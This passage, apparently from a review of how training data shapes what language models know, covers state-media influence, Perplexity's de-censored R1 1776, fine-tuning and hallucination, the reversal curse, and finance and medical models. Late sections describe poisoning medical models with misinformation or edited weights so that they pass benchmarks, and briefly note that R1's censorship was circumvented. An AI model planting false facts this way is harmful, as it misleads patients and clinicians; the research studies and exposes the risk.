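If Chinese state media influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more heavily on its Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions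 that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The team repeated the test on more models, with language models as judges. GPT-4o judged the answers from OpenAI's models, including its own, and Claude Opus did the same for Anthropic's. The gap was wider in the larger model from each company:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
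| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not consistently about Britain or the United States, so a general tendency to be more polite in Chinese can't explain the results. The gap also appeared with 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Other explanations are possible. People who write in Chinese might view their government more favourably even without state media. Chat training in English might also make a model more critical of governments in English than in other languages.

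The team tested whether the pattern holds outside China by asking four models about the leaders and institutions of 37 other countries, in English and in each country's national language. The countries were each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were similar to those in English or slightly more critical.

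This makes the simplest alternative explanation less likely, because if people just wrote more kindly about their own country in their own language, the gap should also appear in Norway and Denmark. But countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways, such as how much text they publish online and how risky it is to criticise the government. The comparison can't separate the effect of state media from that of silenced critics, although both result from state control.

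The evidence that state media influences commercial models is therefore good but indirect. State media text is in a public corpus, commercial models can complete some of its phrases, and training on it changes a small model in the expected direction. No one knows how much of the difference between GPT-4o's English and Chinese answers comes from state media. Measuring this would require pretraining a large model twice, once with the matching documents and once without.

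The commercial models in the main tests are now old, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the memorisation, language and cross-country results with newer ones. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces new data for studying other governments, a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages built partly to measure how much state media is in the web text that developers use. The paper also raises the question of whether retrieving such articles changes a model's answers. If it does, state media could influence a chatbot without being in its training data.

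### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship with more training. It released the result, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025 (TestingCatalog, *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*). According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a system that detects sensitive questions in several languages. The system found 40,000 suitable user prompts. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that Perplexity used only prompts from users who had given permission. The company then paired questions with factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on them.

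eWeek describes the change in one answer. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, which included the risk that China would retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks.

Perplexity says on the page accompanying the weights that R1 1776 gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models to judge how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. This measures whether the model is willing to answer, but not whether its answers are accurate or unbiased. Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 performed as well as R1 on maths and reasoning tests.

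Rager and colleagues independently tested a smaller R1 1776, which has 70 billion parameters and, like DeepSeek-R1-70B, is based on Llama 3.3. At its normal precision of 16 bits per weight, it answered questions on Chinese political topics. A version that stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version answered. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version gave a standard DeepSeek refusal.

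The 8-bit version was also the one Perplexity's customers used. The company had evaluated the more precise model during development, but an engineer confirmed that its API ran the compressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Publishing weights lets outsiders run a model apart from its original service, but the next company to host it may change its behaviour again.

Storing weights less precisely can't teach a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. Perplexity's training must have suppressed the refusals without removing them, and they reappeared when the weights became less precise.

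DeepSeek had probably likewise suppressed R1's knowledge without erasing it, but R1 1776 is weak evidence for this. Although the facts came back after fairly modest training, Perplexity's training data contained factual answers about the censored subjects, so the model could have learned some of the facts from them. To rule this out, someone could train R1 on answers about half of the 300 subjects and test it on the other half. If it then gave correct details about subjects missing from the new data, those details must have come from its earlier training.

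Researchers who got past the censorship without retraining the model have provided better evidence that it learned the censored facts. Rager and colleagues got an R1 model to describe in detail the student-led protests of 1989, which it normally refused to discuss. Naseh and colleagues report getting past R1's censorship on about 98% of their samples. An uncensored answer can still be wrong, but a model can't reliably supply names and dates that it never learned.

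How hard it is to remove censorship from a model depends on whether the model ever learned the censored facts. If it learned a fact and then learned to avoid it, a fairly small amount of training may be enough to make it answer. If censors kept the fact out of all the training text, or a developer filtered it out before pretraining, the model can only learn it from new text or look it up when it answers.

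## Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on questions with the right answers can teach it facts it has never seen, but the model learns them slowly and starts to get old ones wrong.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested what their model already knew. They asked it each question many times, with different sample questions and answers before it, and sorted the questions into four categories by how reliably the model answered them. A question was HighlyKnown if the model always got it right and Unknown if it never did, with MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown in between. The questions were about simple facts, such as the capital of a country, so learning one answer barely helped the model with another.

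They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of Unknown questions. It learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others, and at first they did little harm. But as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions whose answers it had known before fine-tuning, roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown answers it had learned.

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in three others. Kaplan's team trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. In the smallest model, test accuracy reached 93% within the first two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown answers. When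 the team left out the Unknown questions, accuracy ended at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Because the damage comes late, a developer can avoid most of it by stopping training early, but by then the model has hardly learned the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know". This kept accuracy from falling late in training on the questions the model still answered, but it doesn't teach the model the new facts either.

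### Guessing or interference

The usual explanation for the mistakes is that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. Suppose a training question asks where the animal charity has its wildlife hospital, and nothing in the model's weights connects the charity with any city. Training raises the probability of "Leeds" anyway. After thousands of such examples, the model may have learned to produce a plausible answer whether or not its weights support one. This explanation fits a finding cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response imitates the answers its training data gave to unfamiliar questions.

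Kaplan and colleagues compared this explanation with another, that new facts interfere with old ones the model represents similarly. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some of the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no basis for the answer in either case, so if it was only learning to guess, both sets should have done similar damage.

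The model learned both sets of facts completely, but a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. A smaller test used 10,000 facts of each kind and added partly scrambled names. The more closely the names resembled real cities in the model's internal representation, the more accuracy it lost, from 2.1 points for the identifiers to 10.3 for the realistic names.

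To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as a table that links a vector for each subject, its key k, to an answer. A training step on a new place j, with answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old place h by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the direction in the model's output that represents answer y, and ū is the average direction of the answers it currently predicts. The first product is large for the answer the model is learning. The second measures how similar the two places' keys are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and if enough of these changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece has little effect on Milan, because their keys have little in common.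 The formula is a simplification meant to predict which facts will degrade most, not how many the model will lose.

This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out guessing. If a model could learn to guess only about things that resemble its training examples, training on random identifiers would also do little harm to its answers about real cities. The experiment also tested only questions the model could answer beforehand, but a habit of guessing should show up most on questions it could never answer.

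The damage is largely avoidable in any case. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known questions for one pass and froze a copy of it. They then continued training on all the questions, with a penalty for departing from the frozen copy's predictions:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

Accuracy on old facts dropped by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves helped much less.

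### Leaving out what the model doesn't know

Ordinary fine-tuning data also contains facts that the model doesn't know, even when the developer only wants to teach it how to answer. If these facts encourage guessing, removing them should reduce errors. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried this on 3,468 questions and answers from a crowd-sourced collection, using a base model with 4 billion parameters.

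A second language model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. The team treated a claim as known if at least two of its five questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. The second model then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

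After it was fine-tuned on the rewritten answers, the model wrote biographies of 500 people, and the team checked its claims against Wikipedia. They also tested two earlier methods, one that replaces the training answers with the base model's own answers and another that removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
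|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model couldn't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Removing the claims that the model couldn't recall reduced errors. The table implies that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. But the model also refused to write about half of the people, and supported claims fell by half. Becker and colleagues found that the refusals were almost entirely about people on whom the ordinary model had hallucinated, so this is probably a good trade for a reader who can't check the answers. They also report a score that rises from 34 to 76, but it overstates the improvement because it counts every refusal as fully correct. They warn against reading the increase as better factual writing.

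The method that removed low-probability claims provides the better evidence about guessing, because it reduced unsupported claims by about a third while causing no extra refusals and hardly changing the number of supported claims. The base model's own answers didn't help, presumably because they contained its mistakes.

A second test covered about 500 people and things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. Removing the claims that the model couldn't recall raised the share of supported claims on this test from 76.6% to 84.2%, and the number of refusals from 2 to 55.

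### Memorised sentences that can't answer questions

None of this helps a developer who wants to add the facts. They may have documents instead of questions, and a model can memorise a document without being able to answer questions about it.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Her biography has six sentences, one for each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the question format, so a correct answer in the test had to come from the person's biography.

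When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. But after fine-tuning, a model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Using a larger model and showing it each biography 1,350 times didn't solve the problem.

Five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Shuffling seems to have mattered more than rewording. Five rewordings in a fixed order gave 41%, while five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%.

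The reason is that the model predicts each word from the text before it. In the single biography, the model has already read Anya's date of birth, home town, university and subject when it has to predict "Meta". It can learn that someone with those details works at Meta, without connecting the employer to her name. A question that gives only her name then lacks the cues it needs. If the sentences are shuffled, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from her name alone.

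Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the model reached the words immediately before the employer. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was right nearly every time as soon as the model had read the name.

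Including several varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people with only one. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even when each person had a single biography. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should rewrite rare but important documents before pretraining, because fine-tuning often comes too late to make the facts usable. Their models were small and trained only on invented biographies and questions about them, so these measures may matter less for a large model trained on years of web text.

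### Facts that work in one direction

Varied wording isn't enough if every version puts the parts of a fact in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, each in 30 wordings. In one group, the description always came before the name, as in a sentence that begins with a piece of music and ends with its composer. Given the description in a new question, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time.

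In another group, the name came first. When asked about the name, the model gave the right description 50% of the time under a strict scoring rule, but when given the description, it never produced the right name. The right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger datasets didn't help, and neither did additional examples that showed other facts in both orders.

A model trained on sentences that begin with Anya's name could learn where and when she was born and still be unable to say which MIT communications graduate was born in Princeton on that date. This is because learning to predict "Princeton" after "Anya" doesn't train a model to predict "Anya" after "Princeton". Models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so this isn't a failure of logic.

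Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. They couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, so this evidence is less direct. GPT-4 may also have refused some questions to protect people's privacy, although base models without chat training had the same difficulty.

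The simplest remedy is to write each fact in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that, in a controlled study, this made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) automated this by training on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that adding a kind of regularising example to the training data is enough.

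These remedies may teach a model each direction of a fact separately, rather than one fact it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. The methods helped with reversed questions only when the model had to predict the missing name itself during training, and the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If this holds more generally, a developer has to teach each direction separately.

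### Active Reading

A developer can't easily anticipate every order and angle from which someone might ask about a document. So in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) gave the model a document and prompted it to generate ways to study the contents. For a Wikipedia article about an engineering award, these included putting the winners on a timeline, writing a rhyme with their names, and connecting them with facts it had already learned. The model then carried out each strategy, and its output became training text.

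The team tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia. Without further training, it answered 7% correctly. Fine-tuning on the original articles raised this to 16%, on paraphrases to 26%, and on generated questions and answers to 48%. Active Reading reached 66% when the model was told what sort of test to prepare for, and 63% when it wasn't. Generating more paraphrases stopped helping fairly early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword an article.

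This is strong evidence that later training can add facts, or at least make them much easier to recall, since the original model's pretraining data probably included the same Wikipedia articles. The original model also scored 66% when given the relevant article in its prompt, so Active Reading roughly matched retrieval for that model. A larger chat model with the article in its prompt scored 91%.

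The gain required generating about 4 billion words from roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, or more than 600,000 words per article. Accuracy also fell substantially when the team added study material for 4 or 16 times as many articles. One model, asked who won the engineering award in 2010, named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. This looks like the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe, since the award's winners are easy to confuse.

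To handle more articles, the team raised the learning rate thirtyfold and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. They eventually generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia, and the resulting model did better on factual questions than a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. By then the method resembled continued pretraining far more than ordinary fine-tuning. Synthetic document finetuning also depends on generating many varied documents, but it starts from a claim the developer has chosen.

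### What the new facts cost

Active Reading started from a base model. Adding facts to a finished chatbot, as some developers of specialised medical models do, also risks changing how it behaves. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers from either technical documents or biomedical articles. The biomedical articles appeared after the models were released, so the models can't have seen them in pretraining. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

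After one pass through the data, the models could answer about 15 percentage points more of the test questions on the new facts. But they had become terse, and their scores on most general tests collapsed:

| Test | Average change in accuracy | Median answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −44.9 points | 190 words, 20 words |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | −28.0 points | 242 words, 42 words |
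| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | −36.0 points | 122 words, 54 words |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | −30.5 points | 46 words, 23 words |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | −0.4 points | no written answer |

In one test, the prompt asked for a letter, entirely in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words and followed the instruction. The fine-tuned model wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

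The models learned the style of the new answers much more thoroughly than their content, as the counting argument predicts. But a single pass is far less training than Active Reading provides, so the modest gain doesn't show that the facts were especially hard to learn.

MMLU scores barely changed, which suggests that the models kept their general knowledge. But Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by checking which option the model gave the highest probability, while the other tests required it to write an answer, so the contrast is partly due to the testing method. The MMLU result also doesn't contradict the loss of old facts that Kaplan and colleagues measured, because their test covered facts closely related to the new ones, while MMLU covers many unrelated subjects.

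To prevent the damage, Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on those answers, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done with their frozen copy. With this penalty, scores on the five tests fell by an average of 2.4 points instead of 28.1, and the models learned the new facts about as well as they had without it.

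How well the penalty preserved instruction-following depended heavily on the text the team applied it to. The instruction-following score still fell by 43 points when they applied the penalty to the new factual answers. It fell by 14 when they used text the model had generated without a prompt, and by about 3 when they used the model's own answers to instructions. A developer who uses such a penalty to protect old facts therefore can't assume that it will also protect instruction-following.

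## Specialised models in finance and medicine

A developer who wants a model to know a whole field, such as finance or medicine, usually has far more text than the fine-tuning experiments used. The developer can pretrain a new model on that text, continue pretraining an existing model, or leave the existing model unchanged and let it look up facts.

### BloombergGPT

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a new 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg, the financial data company, pretrained on a corpus of about 708 billion tokens, 51% of them financial and 49% general. The general half came from public collections of web pages, books, code and scientific articles. About four fifths of the financial half came from websites that Bloomberg considered financially relevant. Company filings made up 2% of the whole corpus, and the work of Bloomberg's own journalists and analysts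 made up only 0.7%.

On five public tests of financial language, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5. The best of three general models, BLOOM, averaged 54.4 with more than three times as many parameters. On Bloomberg's own sentiment tests, the gap was much wider: BloombergGPT scored 62.5 and the next best model 35.8. BloombergGPT also did about as well as general models of similar size on a set of hard general tasks, so training on financial text doesn't seem to have weakened its general ability much.

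The sentiment tests are weak evidence of financial knowledge, because they largely measure whether a model follows a labelling convention. A headline about a company cutting 10,000 jobs sounds like bad news, but investors may welcome it, and in several of the tests models had to judge the effect on investors' confidence. On news about companies, the three general models scored between 14 and 21. Choosing among the three possible labels at random should score at least 33, so these models were probably consistently misapplying the labels. Wu and colleagues add that BloombergGPT's training data probably included the test articles, though without the labels.

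Another of Bloomberg's tests, which depends more on facts, required the model to find the companies in a passage and give their stock market symbols. It needed to know, for example, that Intel trades as INTC. BloombergGPT averaged 64.8, compared with 58.8 for the general model OPT and 45.4 for BLOOM. BLOOM did slightly better than BloombergGPT when the task was only to pick out names, and OPT beat BloombergGPT on social media, where people often write the symbol themselves. BloombergGPT therefore led mainly where the model had to recall the answer from memory, which suggests that it learned some facts from the financial text. The counting argument would predict this, because company symbols recur constantly in such text.

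The evidence is limited because the general models also differed from BloombergGPT in size, design and amount of training. On the financial tasks, Wu and colleagues compared it only with open models from 2022, so their results can't show whether a stronger general model would have done as well without the financial text. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents a rival project, estimates that training BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million. It also warns that markets change quickly enough to make such a model outdated. The financial documents used to train BloombergGPT ended in July 2022.

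### Medical models and the models they came from

Many builders of medical models spent less by continuing the pretraining of an open model, mostly on biomedical articles from PubMed, a public database. They typically reported better scores on medical exams. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) checked these claims in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing seven medical language models with the exact models they were built from. The two models in each pair had the same size and design, so only the added training could explain a difference.

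A model's score can depend on the layout of a question, so the team chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined 11 layouts with 10 sets of sample questions and kept the combination that gave the model its best score on up to 500 practice questions. They then gave both models the real test of n questions and calculated the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{medical}}(x_i)=y_i] - \mathbb{1}[f_{\text{general}}(x_i)=y_i]\Big)$$

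Each bracketed term is 1 if the model's answer to question x_i matches the correct answer y_i, and 0 if it doesn't. To find out whether luck could explain the difference, the team drew n questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated Δ. They did this 10,000 times. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of the results were all above zero, a loss if they were all below zero, and a tie otherwise.

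With three sample questions in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without sample questions, but its scores were fairly low in absolute terms.

Many of the losses were probably formatting failures. Under the main scoring rule, a model got no credit if it repeated the options or chose several. When the team restricted the models to answering with a single letter, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while wins stayed at about 11%. Training on medical text had apparently made some models worse at answering in the expected format without changing their knowledge much. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Shi and colleagues' chat models.

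Earlier studies found larger gains partly because of how they compared models. Some compared a medical model with an unrelated one, and many used a single prompt for every model or skipped statistical tests. Jeong and colleagues reproduced two of these practices by choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model and counting any difference in accuracy as a win. With no sample questions in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.4% to 70.5%.

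*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) shows how trivial the difference between prompts can be. On one test, the medical model Clinical-Camel did best when the heading "Question" had asterisks around it and an equals sign after it, while its base model, Llama 2, did best with hash marks and a colon. When Llama 2 had to use the prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel's wins over it across the exam tests rose from zero to 54.5%, and its losses fell from 36.4% to zero.

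This extended study covered ten medical models and added questions about real hospital notes. It also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions from the same test, which should remove most differences in format. The two studies together give these results:

| Test | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, three samples | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Exam questions, three samples, single letter only | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |
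| Hospital notes, three samples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Hospital notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

After fine-tuning, the medical models were on average only 1.6 percentage points more accurate on the exam questions. This is probably the best estimate of how much the medical text added to their knowledge. The text added almost nothing on hospital notes, which look very different from journal articles.

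Jeong and colleagues think the base models may already have learned much of this material, since public pretraining collections often include PubMed. For example, the general half of BloombergGPT's corpus included about 25 billion tokens from PubMed, roughly five times as many as Bloomberg's own writers supplied. A developer who continues training a model on such articles may mostly be repeating text from its pretraining.

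### Newer medical models

More recent tests show more benefit from medical training. *Medmarks* (2026) left out many older medical models as outdated and compared six recent ones with their general counterparts. The medical models did better on most of the datasets, which counts against a general conclusion that medical training is useless. One of these comparisons is unfair, however, because the medical model Baichuan-M2 reasons before it answers and its base model doesn't.

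*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that two medical models improved on their base models by about 17% and 20% in relative terms. But Qwen3-8B, a general model without medical tuning, had the best average score in the paper's tests. Someone choosing a model for medical questions may therefore gain more from a newer general model than from a medical version of an older one.

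The benefit also seems to shrink as models grow. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with MedGemma, its medical version. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma diagnosed more accurately in most specialties, with the largest improvement in kidney medicine. At 27 billion, it had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology. Larger models may retain more of the medicine in their general training text, which would leave less for medical training to add.

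*Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, a study of Italian medical exams, likewise found no notable improvement from fine-tuning on medical data. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models, apart from the larger MedGemma, did no better than several general ones. The models also differed in size, design and age, so the paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each medical model with the base model it was built from.

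Comparing a medical model with its exact base model no longer isolates the effect of medical text, because some builders now use reinforcement learning or carefully checked examples of medical reasoning. The choice of text also matters. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites one experiment in which further training on a field's text made a model worse at predicting that text, and a study in which medical models trained on a well-chosen 1% of a dataset matched those trained on all of it.

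### Mixing the field into pretraining

Most of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested got their extra medical text after pretraining, whereas BloombergGPT had financial text in its pretraining mix. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this timing matters. They work with DatologyAI, a data curation company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their experiment is well controlled.

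The team pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general text. For the others, documents from a single field made up between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens from the start of pretraining. The three fields were chemistry, mathematical proofs and music in written notation, with about 300 million tokens each. The team then fine-tuned every model, including those pretrained only on general text, on the documents from one field until its predictions on unseen documents from that field stopped improving.

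Such a small collection has to be repeated many times. If the field's documents contain D tokens and make up a share δ of a pretraining run of T tokens, the number of passes through them is

$$E = \frac{\delta T}{D}$$

At a share of 5%, this comes to about 33 passes.

Early mixing reduced the final loss on unseen documents by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Models with early mixing needed 1.4 to 1.75 times less pretraining to match the best results of models without it. On related multiple-choice tests, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. In the proofs experiment, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a model three times its size that had seen proofs only during fine-tuning, but in chemistry early mixing closed just 23% of the gap between the two model sizes.

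Baek and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less memorisation. A model trained only on a small collection soon starts to memorise the documents, and its predictions on new ones get worse. In these experiments, that happened after roughly five passes of fine-tuning. When the field's documents are mixed with general text during pretraining, a model can train on them dozens of times before memorisation outweighs learning. A model pretrained on the field's documents also changes less during fine-tuning, so it forgets less of everything else. Adding general text to fine-tuning helped the models without this pretraining, but they still performed worse.

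The method works best for fields that are rare in ordinary pretraining text. In a translation experiment, the team reduced the share of Japanese in the general text from 10% to 0.1%, and the benefit of including translations early rose from about 2% to 5%.

The collection of specialised documents also has to be large enough. With 30 million tokens or fewer, the benefit shrank as pretraining went on and could become negative, because the model had seen the documents too many times. The 30-million-token collection worked better when added only during the last tenth of pretraining. A collection of 3 million tokens was too small even for this late addition.

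The best share of field text depends on the length of the run. To predict it, Baek and colleagues split the loss on unseen documents into the loss on the training documents and a gap caused by memorisation. In simplified notation, they write it as

$$L_{\text{test}}(T) = A\,T^{-a} + C + G\,T^{g}$$

Here A is a constant, while a, C, G and g depend on the share of field text. The first term falls as training continues, while the last grows. With a larger share, the model learns the field faster but also starts memorising sooner. The team used only runs with shares of up to 5% to predict, correctly, that a 10% share would start to do harm after about 70 billion tokens.

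These results fit with Jeong and colleagues' findings better than they first seem to. If the base models' pretraining data already included PubMed, the models had in effect received the early mixing, and further training had little left to add. However, Baek and colleagues' experiments didn't include medicine or finance, and their main measure was the loss over all tokens, so a 2% reduction could come from better prediction of musical notation as easily as from better prediction of facts.

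Hospital notes are a good medical test of specialised training data because they are private and mostly absent from the web. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes Lang1, a family of models pretrained on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version averaged 0.85 on five clinical prediction tasks. This score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Lang1 beat fine-tuned models up to 70 times its size.

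Without fine-tuning, however, Lang1 scored close to 0.5 throughout pretraining. Pretraining on the notes made fine-tuning more effective but didn't by itself enable the model to make these predictions. The tasks also require judging a patient's risk, so success on them doesn't show that Lang1 would answer medical questions correctly.

### False facts that exams miss

A specialised model can sound right and score well despite having learned false information. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a tiny share of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers but scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean text.

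So little misinformation may have been enough because a tiny share of a corpus can be a large share of its text about one subject. Suppose a corpus contains millions of medical documents, but only 200 discuss the side effects of a particular drug. Adding 200 false documents about those side effects would hardly change the corpus as a whole, but half of its documents on the subject would then be false.

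*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a similar result, achieved without any training text. Researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to make it repeat false medical claims, without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 false claims. The result shows that a model can be wrong about specific facts without getting worse at medicine in general, though it is only indirect evidence about training text.

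A medical exam tests only a small sample of what a model has learned. If a model has learned a false claim about a drug that the exam doesn't cover, its score won't change. MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, has 1,273 test questions. If a false claim caused five more wrong answers, the model's score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 2.2 points in either direction, so the fall would be too small to notice.

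Human ratings are no substitute for testing a medical model's accuracy. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* reports that Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, and that raters preferred its answers to physicians' answers on eight of nine clinical measures. But raters can mistake a confident style for accuracy, as they did with the models that imitated ChatGPT. A hospital that plans to rely on a model for advice about drug doses should ask it about those doses, word each question several ways, and check every answer against a trusted source.

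Sometimes a developer wants the model to learn disputed medical claims. In 2023, Mike Adams, who founded the alternative-health site Natural News, announced a free chatbot about nutrition, herbs and natural medicine. *A quack is launching his own ai chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023) quotes the announcement, in which Adams promised that people could run the chatbot offline, where technology companies and governments would be less able to censor it. Greece Fact Check, citing the Australian outlet Crikey, reports that supporters of Adams trained a model called Neo-LLM, a forerunner of his chatbot Enoch, on more than 100,000 Natural News articles. If those articles repeat their claims as consistently as China's scripted news does, a model could well learn the claims along with the tone.

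### Training compared with retrieval

For facts that matter, retrieval is an obvious alternative to training, but recent tests disagree about which works better.

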